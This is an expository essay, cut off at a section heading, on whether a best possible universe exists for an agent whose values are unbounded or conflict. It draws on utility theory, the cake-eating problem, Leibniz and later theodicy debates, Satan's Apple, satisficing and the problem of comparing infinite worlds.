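# Whether there can be an optimal universe when values are unbounded and conflict

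## What it means to ask for the best possible universe

The best possible universe for an agent is the one that ranks highest by the agent's own final values, out of every way things could be. In decision theory, an agent is anything that can deliberate and act. Its final or *terminal values* are the things it wants for their own sake. A person may want money only for what it buys, but want her children to be happy for no further reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds*, philosophers have spoken of possible worlds at least since Leibniz, who argued that God had made the best of them. Without the theology, the question is whether any universe would be best by a particular agent's values, and if so, which one.

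A *world* here is a complete way the universe could be, through all of space and time. Ordinary preferences already rank something similar. *Rationality preferences and utility theory* gives the example of a person who wants coffee with cereal at 7 a.m. but beer on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn, so a preference for beer is shorthand for a preference between complete states of affairs.

In *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, the economist Rubinstein describes a rational decision maker as someone who answers three questions: what is feasible, what is desirable, and which feasible alternative is most desirable. To choose a best universe, an agent therefore needs a set of worlds to choose from (the *feasible set*), a ranking of those worlds, and a world at the top of the ranking. Rubinstein's model also assumes that the agent knows every alternative and can calculate without limit or error.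 We can keep both assumptions, because the difficulties with a best universe arise even for an agent with these abilities.

Rubinstein's key assumption is that finding out what is feasible is separate from deciding what is desirable. An agent that ranks one world above another keeps that order whatever other worlds are available. So narrowing the set of feasible worlds changes the agent's choice only if it removes the world the agent chose, or if the original set had no best world.

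### Three readings of "possible"

The size of the feasible set depends on what "possible" means, which varies with context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) lists ten uses of "cannot". Its examples include travelling faster than light, which the laws of nature rule out; getting from London to New York in under an hour, which is impossible because nobody has built a fast enough plane; and leaving the palace, which is impossible because somebody locked the doors.

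In "the best possible universe", "possible" can mean logically possible, physically possible or within the agent's reach. A world is logically possible if its full description is consistent with the laws of logic, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the term. It is physically possible if it also obeys the laws of nature. It is within the agent's reach if the agent can bring it about, given the agent's technology, location and a past that the agent cannot change. Every world within reach is physically possible, and every physically possible world is logically possible, but neither statement holds in reverse.

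Philosophers disagree about whether the laws of nature could have been different. Contingentists think they could have been, while necessitarians think they could not. If someone claims to imagine massive bodies that do not obey the law of gravitation, a necessitarian can reply that those bodies have a similar property ("schmass"), with its own laws, instead of mass. If necessitarians are right, a universe where matter behaves in less harmful ways than it does here may be impossible even if it can be described without contradiction.

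The answer can differ between the three readings. Suppose an agent has two terminal values, joy and discovery, and each unit of matter, over the whole history of a world, yields either 3 units of joy or 2 units of discovery. Ten units of matter can then produce 30 units of joy and no discovery, 20 units of discovery and no joy, or a mix such as 15 of joy and 10 of discovery. In general, with *M* units of matter, the agent can have any amounts of joy *J* and discovery *D* as long as *J*/3 + *D*/2 is at most *M*. Other things equal, it always prefers more of either.

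Suppose for now that the agent values a unit of joy and a unit of discovery equally. Suppose also that it can obtain 10 units of matter, while the laws of physics permit worlds with up to 1,000. The best world within its reach then holds 30 units of joy, and the best physically possible world holds 3,000. There is no best logically possible world, because adding a unit of matter never produces a contradiction and always makes room for 3 more units of joy. Logic does not fix the rates of 3 and 2 either, since they are facts about how matter works in the example.

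The best world the agent can reach may also contain different goods from the best physically possible world. If the agent's present technology gets only 1 unit of joy from a unit of matter, but still 2 of discovery, the best reachable world is all discovery, even though the best physically possible world is still all joy.

### Best, undominated and near-optimal worlds

A world is *best* if it is at least as good as every other feasible world, and *undominated* if no feasible world is better. The two are equivalent if the agent can compare every pair of worlds, but otherwise a world can be undominated without being best.

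The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has worked on this distinction for decades, using the terms "optimal" (best) and "maximal" (undominated). *Reason and Justice* (Sen, 2016) describes a man called Ashraf who can prevent one of two terrorist attacks but not both. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh and kill nobody, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf may reason as well as anyone can and still not conclude that either rescue is at least as good as the other. Both rescues are then undominated, but neither is best. He can still reasonably pick either, since both are better than letting, say, the whole of Iraq be destroyed. An earlier paper, *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997), argues that such cases matter in practice because people may have to choose even if they have not finished judging.

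Two further terms apply when worlds have numerical values. The *supremum* is the lowest ceiling on the values of the feasible worlds, whether or not any world reaches it. A *near-optimal* world is one whose value lies within some chosen margin of a finite supremum. Small sets of numbers are enough to show how these terms differ, if each number stands for the value of one feasible world:

| Values of the feasible worlds | Best | Supremum | Near-optimal (margin 0.01) |
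|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All numbers below 1 | None | 1 | 0.99 and above |
| All whole numbers | None | None that is finite | None |

If larger numbers are better, neither the numbers below 1 nor the whole numbers have an undominated member, meaning one that no other member exceeds. For any number below 1, the number halfway between it and 1 is larger, as 0.95 is larger than 0.9. An agent choosing from this set cannot have the best, but it can get as close as it likes to the ceiling of 1, which is outside the set. For any whole number, the next one is larger, and there is no ceiling from which to measure a shortfall.

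### From rankings to numbers

An agent starts with preferences, and the meaning of any numbers we assign to them depends on how we assign them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) begins with two conditions on preferences. *Completeness* requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. An agent that prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C has no best option among the three. The classic argument against such preferences is that the agent would pay a little to trade from A to B to C and back to A, ending up where it started with less money.

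When an agent meets both conditions over a finite set of options, one can give each option a number so that higher means better. This is an *ordinal* utility function. It records only the order of the options, so 1, 2, 3 represents the agent's preferences as well as 1, 2, 900. A finite set ranked this way always has a best member, so only an infinite set can lack one.

Ordinal numbers only rank options, so averaging them is no use for comparing gambles. Suppose one coin toss is between options numbered 2 and 4, and another is between options numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. Replacing the 5 with a 10 keeps the options in the same order but raises the second average to 5, which makes the second toss look better.

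A *cardinal* utility function also measures how far apart the options are. Quiggin (2002) recounts in *Expected utility* that economists of the 1930s and 1940s rebuilt their subject on preferences and seemed to have eliminated utility for good. Almost immediately, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern revived cardinal utility by analyzing choice under uncertainty.

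Their method measures utility with lotteries. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. We then offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when that chance is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 3/4, because the lottery's average utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4, still three quarters of the way up the scale. The only changes we can make to the scale are multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each.

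This assumes that she values a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed when an agent's preferences fit that assumption. Besides completeness and transitivity, they need two conditions:

- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if B is at least as good as A, then mixing each with the same chance of some third option does not reverse the order.

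Both conditions have critics. Many people say they would not accept any chance of death for $10, which conflicts with continuity, though the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. The French economist Maurice Allais gave a harder case against independence. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Removing a 66% chance of $2,400 from both options leaves a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many of the same people then prefer the chance of $2,500. No utility function can represent both choices as maximizing average utility. Cardinal utility therefore depends on conditions that people sometimes violate, and some would defend violating them.

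The same method works for whole futures, at least in principle. *No easy eutopia*, an essay from the research group Forethought, uses "eutopia" to mean a near-best future. Eutopia counts as more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between eutopia and near-term extinction is better than getting that other future for certain. The essay notes that some reasonable moral views don't allow such comparisons.

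### Unbounded goods and unbounded utility

Even if there is no limit to how much joy a world can contain, there may still be a limit to how good a world can be. Lotteries make it possible to separate these two ideas, which are often confused because people use the word "unbounded" for both.

Two agents that care only about joy can rank worlds in the same order but disagree about lotteries. Suppose the first agent's utility is the number of units of joy, *J*, and the second's is *J*/(*J* + 30), so 30 units give the second agent a utility of 0.5, 90 units give 0.75, and no amount gives 1. Both always prefer more joy. The first would give up a certain 30 units for a 1/3 chance of 90 units and otherwise none, while the second would require a 2/3 chance.

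If joy, *J*, has no limit, an agent with utility *J* and an agent with utility *J*/(*J* + 30) both lack a best world, because each always prefers more joy. The second agent's utility has a supremum of 1, however, and a world with 2,970 units of joy comes within 0.01 of it. The first agent's utility has no upper bound, so no world is near-optimal for that agent. Whether a best world exists depends only on how an agent ranks the worlds, but whether near-optimal worlds exist also depends on the cardinal scale of the agent's utility.

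*Unbounded value* means that for any level of value, some possible world exceeds it. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* gives the example of a version of total utilitarianism that values gambles at their expected value, where enough happy people can bring the total to any level. Value can be unbounded even if it grows more slowly than resources. If value were the square root of joy, quadrupling joy would only double value, but value would still pass any level as joy increased. An unbounded utility function also allows a best feasible world if the feasible set is small enough. With 10 units of matter, the best world for the agent with utility *J* is the one with 30 units of joy.

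### Two suspected faults

The ranking of possible worlds may have no top. If matter is unlimited, then for any world the agent names, there is a better one with more joy and more discovery. Asking for an "undominated" world instead of the "best" one does not help, because every world is dominated by another.

The other suspicion is that there is no single ranking. Counting joy and discovery equally was only a stipulation, and completeness, the requirement that an agent can compare any two options, is doubtful even in small cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether an agent should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Most decision theorists, following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, require only that an agent could fill such gaps without breaking the other requirements of rationality. But there may be several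 ways to fill them. With 10 units of matter, a world of 30 units of joy is best if the two goods count equally, and a world of 20 units of discovery is best if discovery counts double. If the agent has no rate for trading one good against the other, every world that uses all 10 units is undominated and none is best. More information might settle the rate, but Sen argues that some gaps remain even after all possible reasoning. Isaiah Berlin went further and held that some ultimate values exclude one another in principle.

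Each of these two faults can occur without the other. An agent that cares only about joy can rank every world by its amount of joy, but if matter is unlimited, none of them is best. An agent with no rate for trading joy against discovery finds no best world even among those it can make from 10 units of matter. An incomplete ranking can still have a top, however. Suppose this second agent has only three options: a world with 30 units of joy, a world with 20 units of discovery, and a world that uses 20 units of matter to have the same amounts of both. It cannot rank the first two against each other, but the third is better than either, so it is best.

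## When every world can be improved on

If worlds rank like the whole numbers, with a better one after each, then none is best. A theorem of mathematical analysis gives conditions that guarantee a best world. When a ranking has no top, at least one of those conditions fails, and it helps to know which one.

### When a best world must exist

Let *X* be the set of feasible worlds and *u*(*x*) the utility of a world *x*. If *X* is compact and non-empty, and *u* is continuous on *X*, then some world *x*\* in *X* is best, meaning that *u*(*x*\*) ≥ *u*(*x*) for every *x* in *X*.

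Continuity means that value does not jump. If one world is better than another, small enough changes to either of them leave the order as it was. (The continuity condition on lotteries is a separate one.)

When two numbers describe each world, such as its joy *J* and its discovery *D*, a set of worlds is compact if it is bounded and closed. *Bounded* means that neither number goes past some fixed limit. *Closed* means that the set includes its own edge, so if feasible worlds get closer and closer to some combination of joy and discovery, that combination is feasible too. With 10 units of matter, each yielding 3 units of joy or 2 of discovery, the feasible combinations fill a triangle whose corners are no goods, 30 units of joy, and 20 units of discovery. The triangle includes its edge because the agent can use all 10 units.

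Even an unbounded utility function has a maximum on this triangle. Suppose the agent's utility is *J* × *D*, so that each unit of joy adds more utility when there is more discovery. *J* × *D* has no limit across all conceivable worlds, but on the triangle it peaks at 150, where the agent uses 5 units of matter for each good and gets 15 units of joy and 10 of discovery.

Small changes to the example can leave the agent with no best world. If matter is unlimited, the set is unbounded and utility can always go higher. If every process wastes at least a little matter, the agent can never use all 10 units. The set then no longer includes its edge, and utility can get as close to 150 as the agent likes without reaching it. If the agent instead regards a world as worthless unless some matter stays untouched, the set is still compact, but utility drops from nearly 150 to 0 at the edge, so again no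 world is best. However, the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. An agent that wants as little joy as possible has a best world no matter how much matter there is.

The proof uses only the ranking of worlds, not numerical values. Suppose that for every feasible world there is a better feasible one. For each feasible world *x*, collect all the feasible worlds that *x* beats. Together these collections cover the whole feasible set, and because the ranking is continuous, each collection is open, meaning that it contains every feasible world sufficiently similar to one of its members. Compactness means that whenever open collections cover a set, finitely many of them cover it. So some finite list of worlds would between them beat every feasible world, including the best world on the list. But nothing on the list beats that one, which is a contradiction. A compact feasible set, like a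 finite one, must therefore contain a world that no other feasible world beats.

### A finite stock with no best use

An agent with a finite stock of resources always has a best world if finitely many numbers are enough to describe a world. An endless history takes infinitely many numbers to describe, so a finite stock doesn't guarantee a best world in that case.

The standard example is the *cake-eating problem*, in which one person has a cake that cannot grow back and unlimited time to eat it. *Non-cooperative resource exploitation by patient players* (Mitra and Sorger, 2014) credits the mathematical economist David Gale (1967) with the result that a person who cares equally about all periods has no best plan. Suppose that eating an amount *c* in one period gives a utility of √*c*, so that a second slice in the same period adds less than the first. Eating a cake of size 1 in equal slices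 over *n* periods then gives a total utility of *n* × √(1/*n*) = √*n*, which keeps rising as *n* increases.

| Periods | Slice per period | Utility per period | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 100 | 1/100 | 1/10 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 1/1,000 | 1,000 |

One cake can therefore give any amount of utility if the person spreads it thinly enough. As the slices get thinner, each day gets closer to a day with no cake, and total utility grows without limit. But a plan of never eating gives zero utility, so if plans count as similar when they are similar on each day, utility is discontinuous there.

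Unequal slices don't give a best plan either. If a plan has unequal slices on any two days, evening them out raises a finite total, because √*c* flattens as *c* grows. For example, slices of 1/4 and nothing give a total utility of 1/2, while two slices of 1/8 give about 0.71. If the slices are equal on every day for ever, each must be zero, because the cake is finite, and eating anything would be better. So every plan with a finite total has a better one. Some plans have an infinite total. If the slice on day *t* is proportional to 1/*t*², the slices can add up to one cake, but the daily utilities are proportional to 1/*t* and their sum has no limit. Evening out the first two slices of that plan still looks like an improvement, but whether it is one depends on how infinite totals compare.

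The result also holds for other utility functions besides the square root. Mitra and Sorger use a family of functions in which eating *c* gives a utility proportional to *c* raised to the power 1 − α, where α lies between 0 and 1. Equal slices over *n* periods then give a total utility proportional to *n* to the power α, which also grows without limit as *n* increases. If utility were proportional to *c*, with α = 0, every plan that finishes the cake would be tied for best.

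There is a best plan again if the person is impatient and multiplies the utility of each period by a factor ρ below 1 for every period of delay. With square-root utility and ρ = 0.9, the best plan is to eat 19% of the remaining cake each period, for a total utility of about 2.3. With ρ = 0.99, the best plan is to eat about 2% each period, for a total of about 7.1. As ρ approaches 1, the share eaten each period approaches zero, while the plan's value rises without limit. An agent that ranks whole histories by its final values may have no reason to count a joy for less because it comes later, in which case it cannot appeal to impatience.

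Oddly, competition also restores a solution, but only because it puts better plans out of each person's reach. Mitra and Sorger show that if several people share the cake and none of them discounts the future, there can be an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. For three people with square-root utility, their equations give an equilibrium in which each person eats a quarter of what is left in every period. Saving a slice now does them little good because the others will eat most of it. Each person's total utility is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which comes to 1. If they had divided the cake into thirds and each had spread a third over 300 periods, each would have had 10.

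A patient agent can still have a best plan, however. Mitra (1992), in *On the Existence of a Stationary Optimal Stock for a Multi-sector Economy*, describes the main result of Gale's paper as a general proof that optimal programmes exist over an infinite future without discounting, for economies with several sectors. With a cake, by contrast, postponing is always attractive because a fixed stock can only run down and thinner slices are always more efficient. Whether an agent with unlimited time has a best plan depends on what its resources can do as well as how much it has.

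### Aquinas and Leibniz

Theologians met the same difficulty long before economists did, when they considered a God with no resource limits. Thomas Aquinas held in the *Summa Theologiae* that God could always make better things than the ones he made. He thought that the things already in creation could not be better arranged, but that God could make a better universe by adding to them.

In the *Theodicy* (1710), Leibniz argued that if there were no best possible world, God would not have created any. He relied on the principle of sufficient reason, which holds that nothing happens without a reason why it is so and not otherwise. If every possible world could be improved on, any reason God had for choosing one would be a stronger reason for choosing a better one. Since God did create a world, Leibniz concluded that there must be a best one.

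Leibniz agreed that there is no greatest number, so he had to explain why worlds differ from numbers. *Infinite Value and the Best of All Possible Worlds* (Climenhaga 2018) quotes his explanation from later in the *Theodicy*. An opponent objects that for every creature there could be a more perfect one. Leibniz replies that this may be true of a creature but not of the universe, which is infinite because it extends through all future eternity.

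Neither argument helps an agent that is asking only about its own values. The argument from sufficient reason assumes that a perfect chooser has already chosen. Someone who thinks there is no best world can use the same reasoning to conclude that there was no such chooser. The reply about infinity would also need to show that nothing could make an infinite universe better, even though such a universe can still contain pain.

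By the end of the twentieth century most philosophers who discussed the matter seem to have sided against Leibniz. Strickland (2005), in *Determining the Best of All Possible Worlds*, reported that debate had largely stopped about ten years earlier, apparently because of a consensus that the idea of a best world is incoherent: whatever world anyone names, another is better. Climenhaga collects three common arguments for thinking that God could have improved this world:

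- God could have added one more happy person.
- God could have added one more species, if variety is good in itself.
- God could have made some creature suffer less. The philosopher R. M. Perkins's example is a slightly milder toothache for his neighbour's Irish terrier.

Reducing suffering can't produce an endless series of better worlds, because suffering can't fall below zero. The possibility of a milder toothache therefore shows at most that this world is not the best one. Adding people produces such a series only if an extra happy life always makes a world better. An agent that cares about the average quality of life, for example, would see no improvement in adding one more person at the average.

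Kraay (2008), in *Creation, Actualization, and God's Choice Among Possible Worlds*, describes the structures that philosophers have considered: exactly one best world, infinitely many worlds that get better and better, or infinitely many that no other world surpasses. Contemporary defenders of Leibniz try to show that the series of better worlds stops once worlds are infinitely good.

### Can an infinitely good world be improved?

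Climenhaga argues that if God exists, our world is undominated, meaning that no world is better than ours. He does not claim that ours is uniquely best, because other worlds might equal it or be incomparable with it.

He assumes that God never stops creating people, that people live forever in an afterlife, and that each eventually becomes morally perfect and enjoys full communion with God. He thinks that anyone who says God should have added people or relieved suffering ought to grant that a good God would create such a world. It would then contain infinitely many lives, each of them infinitely good.

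Adding a person to a world with infinitely many people does not, in one sense, increase their number. In the same sense, there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, because doubling pairs each whole number with an even one: 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6. A critic can reply that the new world still has everyone the old one has, and one more. Climenhaga answers that there may be no fact about who "everyone" is, because God may be free at each step to choose whom to create. There may also be nobody left to add. If a finite genetic code makes a person who she is, all the possible codes can be listed, and God could create everyone on the list.

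Making a life better is no easier, Climenhaga thinks, because each life in this world is already infinitely good. Critics could look for improvement in smaller parts of a life, such as separate experiences, but he argues that these do not give a workable way to compare worlds.

Rubio (2019), in *In Defense of No Best World*, rejects both parts of this case. He also rejects the proposal in Kraay (2010), *Theism, Possible Worlds, and the Multiverse*, that the best world contains every universe worth creating and no others. On this proposal, leaving out a good universe or adding a bad one would make the world worse. Rubio objects that for any number of copies of each good universe, even an infinite one, there is a larger number, and a world with that many copies is better. Kraay denies that a world can contain exact duplicates. Rubio answers that trivial variants are enough. Certain particles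 can share a location, so one could make variants of a good universe by stacking any number of these particles somewhere out of the way.

Rubio applies the same reasoning to people. There is no largest infinite size, because Georg Cantor proved that every set has more subsets than members. Rubio argues that for each infinite size, there could have been a world with that many people, because any cap would be arbitrary. But no single world could have a person for every size. Given a plausible axiom of set theory, those people would form a set, so the sizes would too, and there would have to be a largest size, which is impossible. So every world has a population of some definite size, and a larger population was possible.

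To counter the claim that infinitely good lives cannot get better, Rubio compares worlds without first adding up what each is worth. He takes the difference between the value of each person's life in one world and its value in the other, then sums these differences. A life counts as zero in a world where the person doesn't exist. Suppose four people have lives worth 100, 104, 108 and 109 in one world. In another, the last of them has a life worth 20, and there are three new people with lives worth 24, 28 and 29. The differences sum to 320 in favour of the first world. The method also works for some infinite worlds. Suppose two worlds share infinitely many people, but the first also has Raul while the second has Lora and Terrence instead, and every life is worth 10. The differences for the shared people are all zero, so the second world is better by 10, although the two populations are the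 same infinite size.

Rubio treats a single life the same way, as a list of experiences. In one world, Clarence eats an average strawberry on his first birthday, forgets it, and later enjoys an infinitely good afterlife. A second world is the same except that the strawberry tastes wonderful. Rubio's rule ranks the second world as better by the difference in taste between the two strawberries.

I find it hard to deny that the strawberry is an improvement, and a ranking based only on infinite totals can't count it as one. But Rubio admits he has no positive argument that there is no best world. He has shown that a reasonable way of ranking infinite worlds leaves room for endless improvement, whereas Climenhaga's does not. Their dispute is also about what is logically possible. If physics or the agent's own power allows only finitely many people, infinite populations are irrelevant.

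### Choosing when nothing is best

If an agent faces an endless series of better worlds, it still has to choose one, because refusing to choose would also bring about some world.

The philosopher John Pollock (1983) illustrated the difficulty with an immortal who owns a bottle of EverBetter wine, which keeps improving forever. Whichever day she picks to drink it, the next day would be better. If she always keeps waiting for a better day, she never drinks the wine, which is worse than drinking it on any day.

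Cliff Landesman (1995) gave a more realistic version, in which the trustees of a charitable trust must decide when to spend its money. Suppose the trust has $1 million, earns 3% a year after inflation, and will always be able to do the same good with a dollar. After 100 years it would have about $19 million and could do about 19 times as much good as today. Waiting another year would always let the trustees do more good, so no date is best, but if they never spent the money they would help nobody. A real trust might also lose everything. If the chance of that is 4% each year, the expected sum shrinks by about 1% a year, and the trustees should spend the money at once. Risk can therefore supply a best date, as impatience supplied a best plan for the cake.

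*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives a version with a worse ending. A man in Purgatory can spend a day in Hell in return for two days in Heaven, a good bargain if a day in Heaven is as good as a day in Hell is bad. As he leaves Hell that evening, God offers him the same bargain again, before his days in Heaven begin. He accepts this offer and every later one, so he spends eternity in Hell.

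Arntzenius and his co-authors explain that the man in Purgatory makes the mistake of judging each offer without asking which later offers he will accept. A bargain that is good alone may not be good when combined with later ones. That explains his case, but they also describe one in which the chooser takes her other choices into account and still seems bound for disaster.

### Satan's Apple

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. God will expel her from the Garden of Eden if and only if she takes infinitely many. Staying matters most to her, and after that she wants as much apple as possible.

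Satan tells Eve to think about one piece of the apple at a time. If she takes finitely many of the other pieces, adding piece 1 gives her more apple and no penalty. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will have to leave the Garden anyway and may as well have piece 1 too. So taking piece 1 is better whatever else she does, and the same is true of every other piece. Eve therefore takes them all and has to leave the Garden.

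Arntzenius and colleagues say that Satan's reasoning is invalid if Eve decides about all the pieces at once. Similar reasoning works in finite cases. If someone is choosing an outfit from a finite wardrobe, and the green trousers look best with every combination of other clothes, they should wear the green trousers. This is because a finite wardrobe has a best outfit, and swapping in the green trousers would improve any outfit without them. Eve has no best selection of pieces, so this argument doesn't apply to her. She can see that taking all the pieces is worse than taking none, and nothing requires her to take them all.

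The apple case shows that there may be no best option even when the goods at stake are finite. If piece 1 is half the apple, piece 2 a quarter, and so on, Eve can take the first ten pieces, which make up all but 1/1,024 of the apple, and still stay in the Garden. She can come as close as she likes to having both the Garden and the whole apple, but at the limit, where she takes every piece, she loses the Garden. Value is discontinuous at that limit, just as it is in the cake case, where it drops to zero if nobody ever eats the cake.

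Matters are worse if Eve must decide about the pieces one after another, faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour. If she can bind herself in advance to take only the first million pieces, she is in the same position as before. If she cannot, planning to stop at a million does not help, because when she reaches the next piece she has every reason to take it. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if Eve is sure her present choice does not influence her later ones, rationality requires her to take every piece. She then loses the Garden because she cannot bind herself, even though she is rational.

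To make this easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with an infinite series of advisors in separate cubicles, each deciding whether she gets one piece. Advisor 37 wants the best for Eve and knows he cannot affect the other decisions. Whatever the others decide, she is better off with piece 37. Binding would also have to be extremely reliable. They credit the philosopher Jamie Dreier with the observation that if Eve had even a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the others, she would be certain to end up with infinitely many.

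Other philosophers doubt this defence. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) argues against the claim that leading an agent to disaster does not count against a decision rule if the disaster happens only to agents who cannot bind themselves. He also finds that the claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, by Bartha, Barker and Hájek, compares Eve with an agent who has circular preferences. Eve prefers taking each additional piece to going without it, but prefers having none to having all. There is nothing obviously wrong with these preferences, yet a trader can exploit her much as he would exploit someone who prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C.

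An agent that could pick a complete world in one act would escape the worst of this, since it could avoid the disastrous limit. But an agent that has to build its world over time might save its resources each century because they will do more good in the next, and so never use them, even though each decision to save would be defensible.

### Is choosing a lesser world a fault?

Even an agent that avoids the limit will pick a world worse than another it could have picked. Philosophers of religion have argued at length about whether this is a defect in the agent, because a perfect being cannot have defects.

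William Rowe's principle is that if a being knowingly creates a world when it could have created a better one, then a better being is possible. Kant made a similar claim in his lectures on theology, that if a world better than God's were possible, a will better than God's would be possible too. Rowe also thought that there is no best world. According to Tucker's *The No Best World Argument*, Rowe's reason was that there is no limit to how much flourishing and well-being a world could contain. Rowe's two claims together imply that no creator could be perfect, because it could always have made a better world.

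Robert Adams denied the principle in 1972. He argued that a creator who makes a less than perfect world need not violate anyone's rights or have a defect of character, because creating its inhabitants can be an act of grace. This seems to me a strong defence against the charge of wronging someone. It gives less help to an agent choosing by its own terminal values, because the better world is better by the standard the agent cares about, whether or not anyone else has a complaint.

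Daniel and Frances Howard-Snyder defended the creator in another way. They imagined a creator who faces an endless series of worlds, each better than the last, decides which are good enough to create, and lets a randomizing machine pick one of those. A second creator does the same and gets a better world. The second creator is luckier, but it is hard to see how luck could make it morally better. If luck can't, Rowe's principle is false.

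Rowe replied that the machine still leaves the creators to decide which worlds are good enough. Another creator could have set a higher standard, and for every standard there is a higher one.

Another difficulty is that the machine cannot give infinitely many worlds the same positive chance, because the chances would add up to more than 1. Equal chances would have to be zero or infinitesimally small. Arntzenius and colleagues show that someone with such beliefs can accept an infinite series of bets, each of which looks favourable, and be certain to lose money overall, though they do not think this makes the beliefs irrational. Even so, the owner of an equal-chance machine would always have reason to press the button again, because whichever world it delivered, finitely many of the acceptable worlds would be worse and infinitely many would be better.

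Unequal chances avoid that problem but bring back the original one. Suppose a machine picks the lowest acceptable world with a chance of 1/2, the next with 1/4, the next with 1/8, and so on. A second machine could use the same chances but deliver the world one place higher in each case. The second machine always gives a better result, and a third could improve on that. There is no best machine, for the same reason that there is no best world. The Howard-Snyders can still say that chance settles which of two equally good creators does better, but whichever randomizer an agent chooses, it could have chosen a better one.

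If Rowe is right that choosing a lesser world is always a fault, then an agent choosing from an endless series of better worlds cannot avoid fault. The agent faces what some philosophers call a rational dilemma, where every available choice is irrational. Those who think nobody can be at fault for failing to do the impossible will say instead that Rowe's principle holds only where a best option exists. I lean towards this second view, since a criticism that applies equally to every possible choice gives no reason to prefer any of them, though some choices may still be better than others.

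### Good enough

A more practical proposal is that the agent should satisfice, a term the economist Herbert Simon introduced for choosing a good enough option without looking for the best. Someone selling a house might decide on an acceptable price and take the first offer above it. This is sensible because better offers take time to find and may never come.

An agent choosing from an endless series of worlds cannot justify stopping this way, because it knows what is available and choosing a better world takes no extra effort. If its threshold is 1,000 units of joy, a world with 2,000 units is good enough, but it could just as easily choose one with 3,000, so the proposal needs some other reason for stopping.

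A ceiling on utility can justify a threshold for satisficing, because you know the most you could be giving up by settling for a nearly optimal option. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine that God lets you live for any finite number of years. If your utility rises with every year but approaches a limit, no lifespan is best, but a very long one comes very close to the limit. Eve can reason the same way about her apple. Once she has all but a thousandth of it, she has little left to gain.

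If your utility is the number of years, you can't reason this way. A million years is half as good as two million and a thousandth as good as a billion, and it is no closer to a maximum than one year is, because there is no maximum. Arntzenius and colleagues say that any threshold is arbitrary. They suggest that we stop asking which choice is rational and only rank the choices. Asking for two years is better than asking for one, asking for three is better than asking for two, and so on.

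For unbounded utility, then, satisficing mostly restates the problem. It permits the agent to stop but doesn't determine where, and Rowe's objection to the randomizing creators applies to any stopping point. A defender could reply that permission to stop is all we should expect, because rational agents already have to pick between equally good options without a reason for preferring one, like the donkey between two identical bales of hay. But the stopping points are not equally good, since an agent that stops at a million years could have had a billion.

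Some agents' values include a threshold. For example, an agent might care only that everybody has a good life. For such an agent, every world that meets this standard is best, so there is no endless series of better worlds. An agent that wants more joy without limit cannot adopt this threshold just to make its decision easier, because it would then be acting on different values.

Practical limits may still determine where the improvement stops. If God will grant only a lifespan that you can write on one page in a fixed notation, you can ask for only finitely many lifespans, so one of them is the longest, though a larger page would allow a longer one.

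## Comparing worlds that contain infinite value

For any finite amount of joy there is a larger one, but an infinite amount exceeds every finite amount. So if an agent can choose among infinite worlds, one of them might be the best, even though no finite world can be. Climenhaga's undominated world, which contains infinitely many infinitely good lives, is one such proposal. The question also arises outside theology because, as Ord (2025) notes in *Evaluating the Infinite*, some mainstream cosmological theories suggest that space is infinite and contains infinitely many inhabited planets.

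To find out whether an infinite world is best, the agent has to compare it with other infinite worlds. The obvious method, adding up the value in each world, usually fails.

### Where addition fails

Suppose the same infinitely many people live in two worlds. Each life is worth 2 in the first world and 1 in the second. Everyone is better off in the first world, but both totals are infinite, so comparing totals ranks the worlds as equal. Finite changes don't affect the total either. If a million of the lives worth 2 fell to −100, the total would still be infinite, and an agent that cared only about totals would be indifferent to the loss.

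Comparing averages ranks some infinite worlds correctly. If the average life is worth 2 in one world and 1 in another, the first world ranks higher. But ⟨1, 1, 1, …⟩ and ⟨0, 1, 1, …⟩ both average 1, although someone is worse off in the second. Ord compares taking the average to putting a dark filter on a camera, which reduces glare but loses detail in the shadows.

If a world contains infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones, it may not have a total at all. Suppose the good lives are worth 2 and the bad ones −1:

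| Order of counting | Running total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, −1, 2, −1, … | 2, 1, 3, 2, 4, 3, … | Rises without limit |
| 2, −1, −1, 2, −1, −1, … | 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0, … | Repeats for ever |
| 2, −1, −1, −1, 2, −1, −1, −1, … | 2, 1, 0, −1, 1, 0, −1, −2, … | Falls without limit |

All three rows can list the same lives, because each has infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones. The order of counting matters unless the total value of the good lives, or of the bad lives, is finite.

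### Bliss and overtaking

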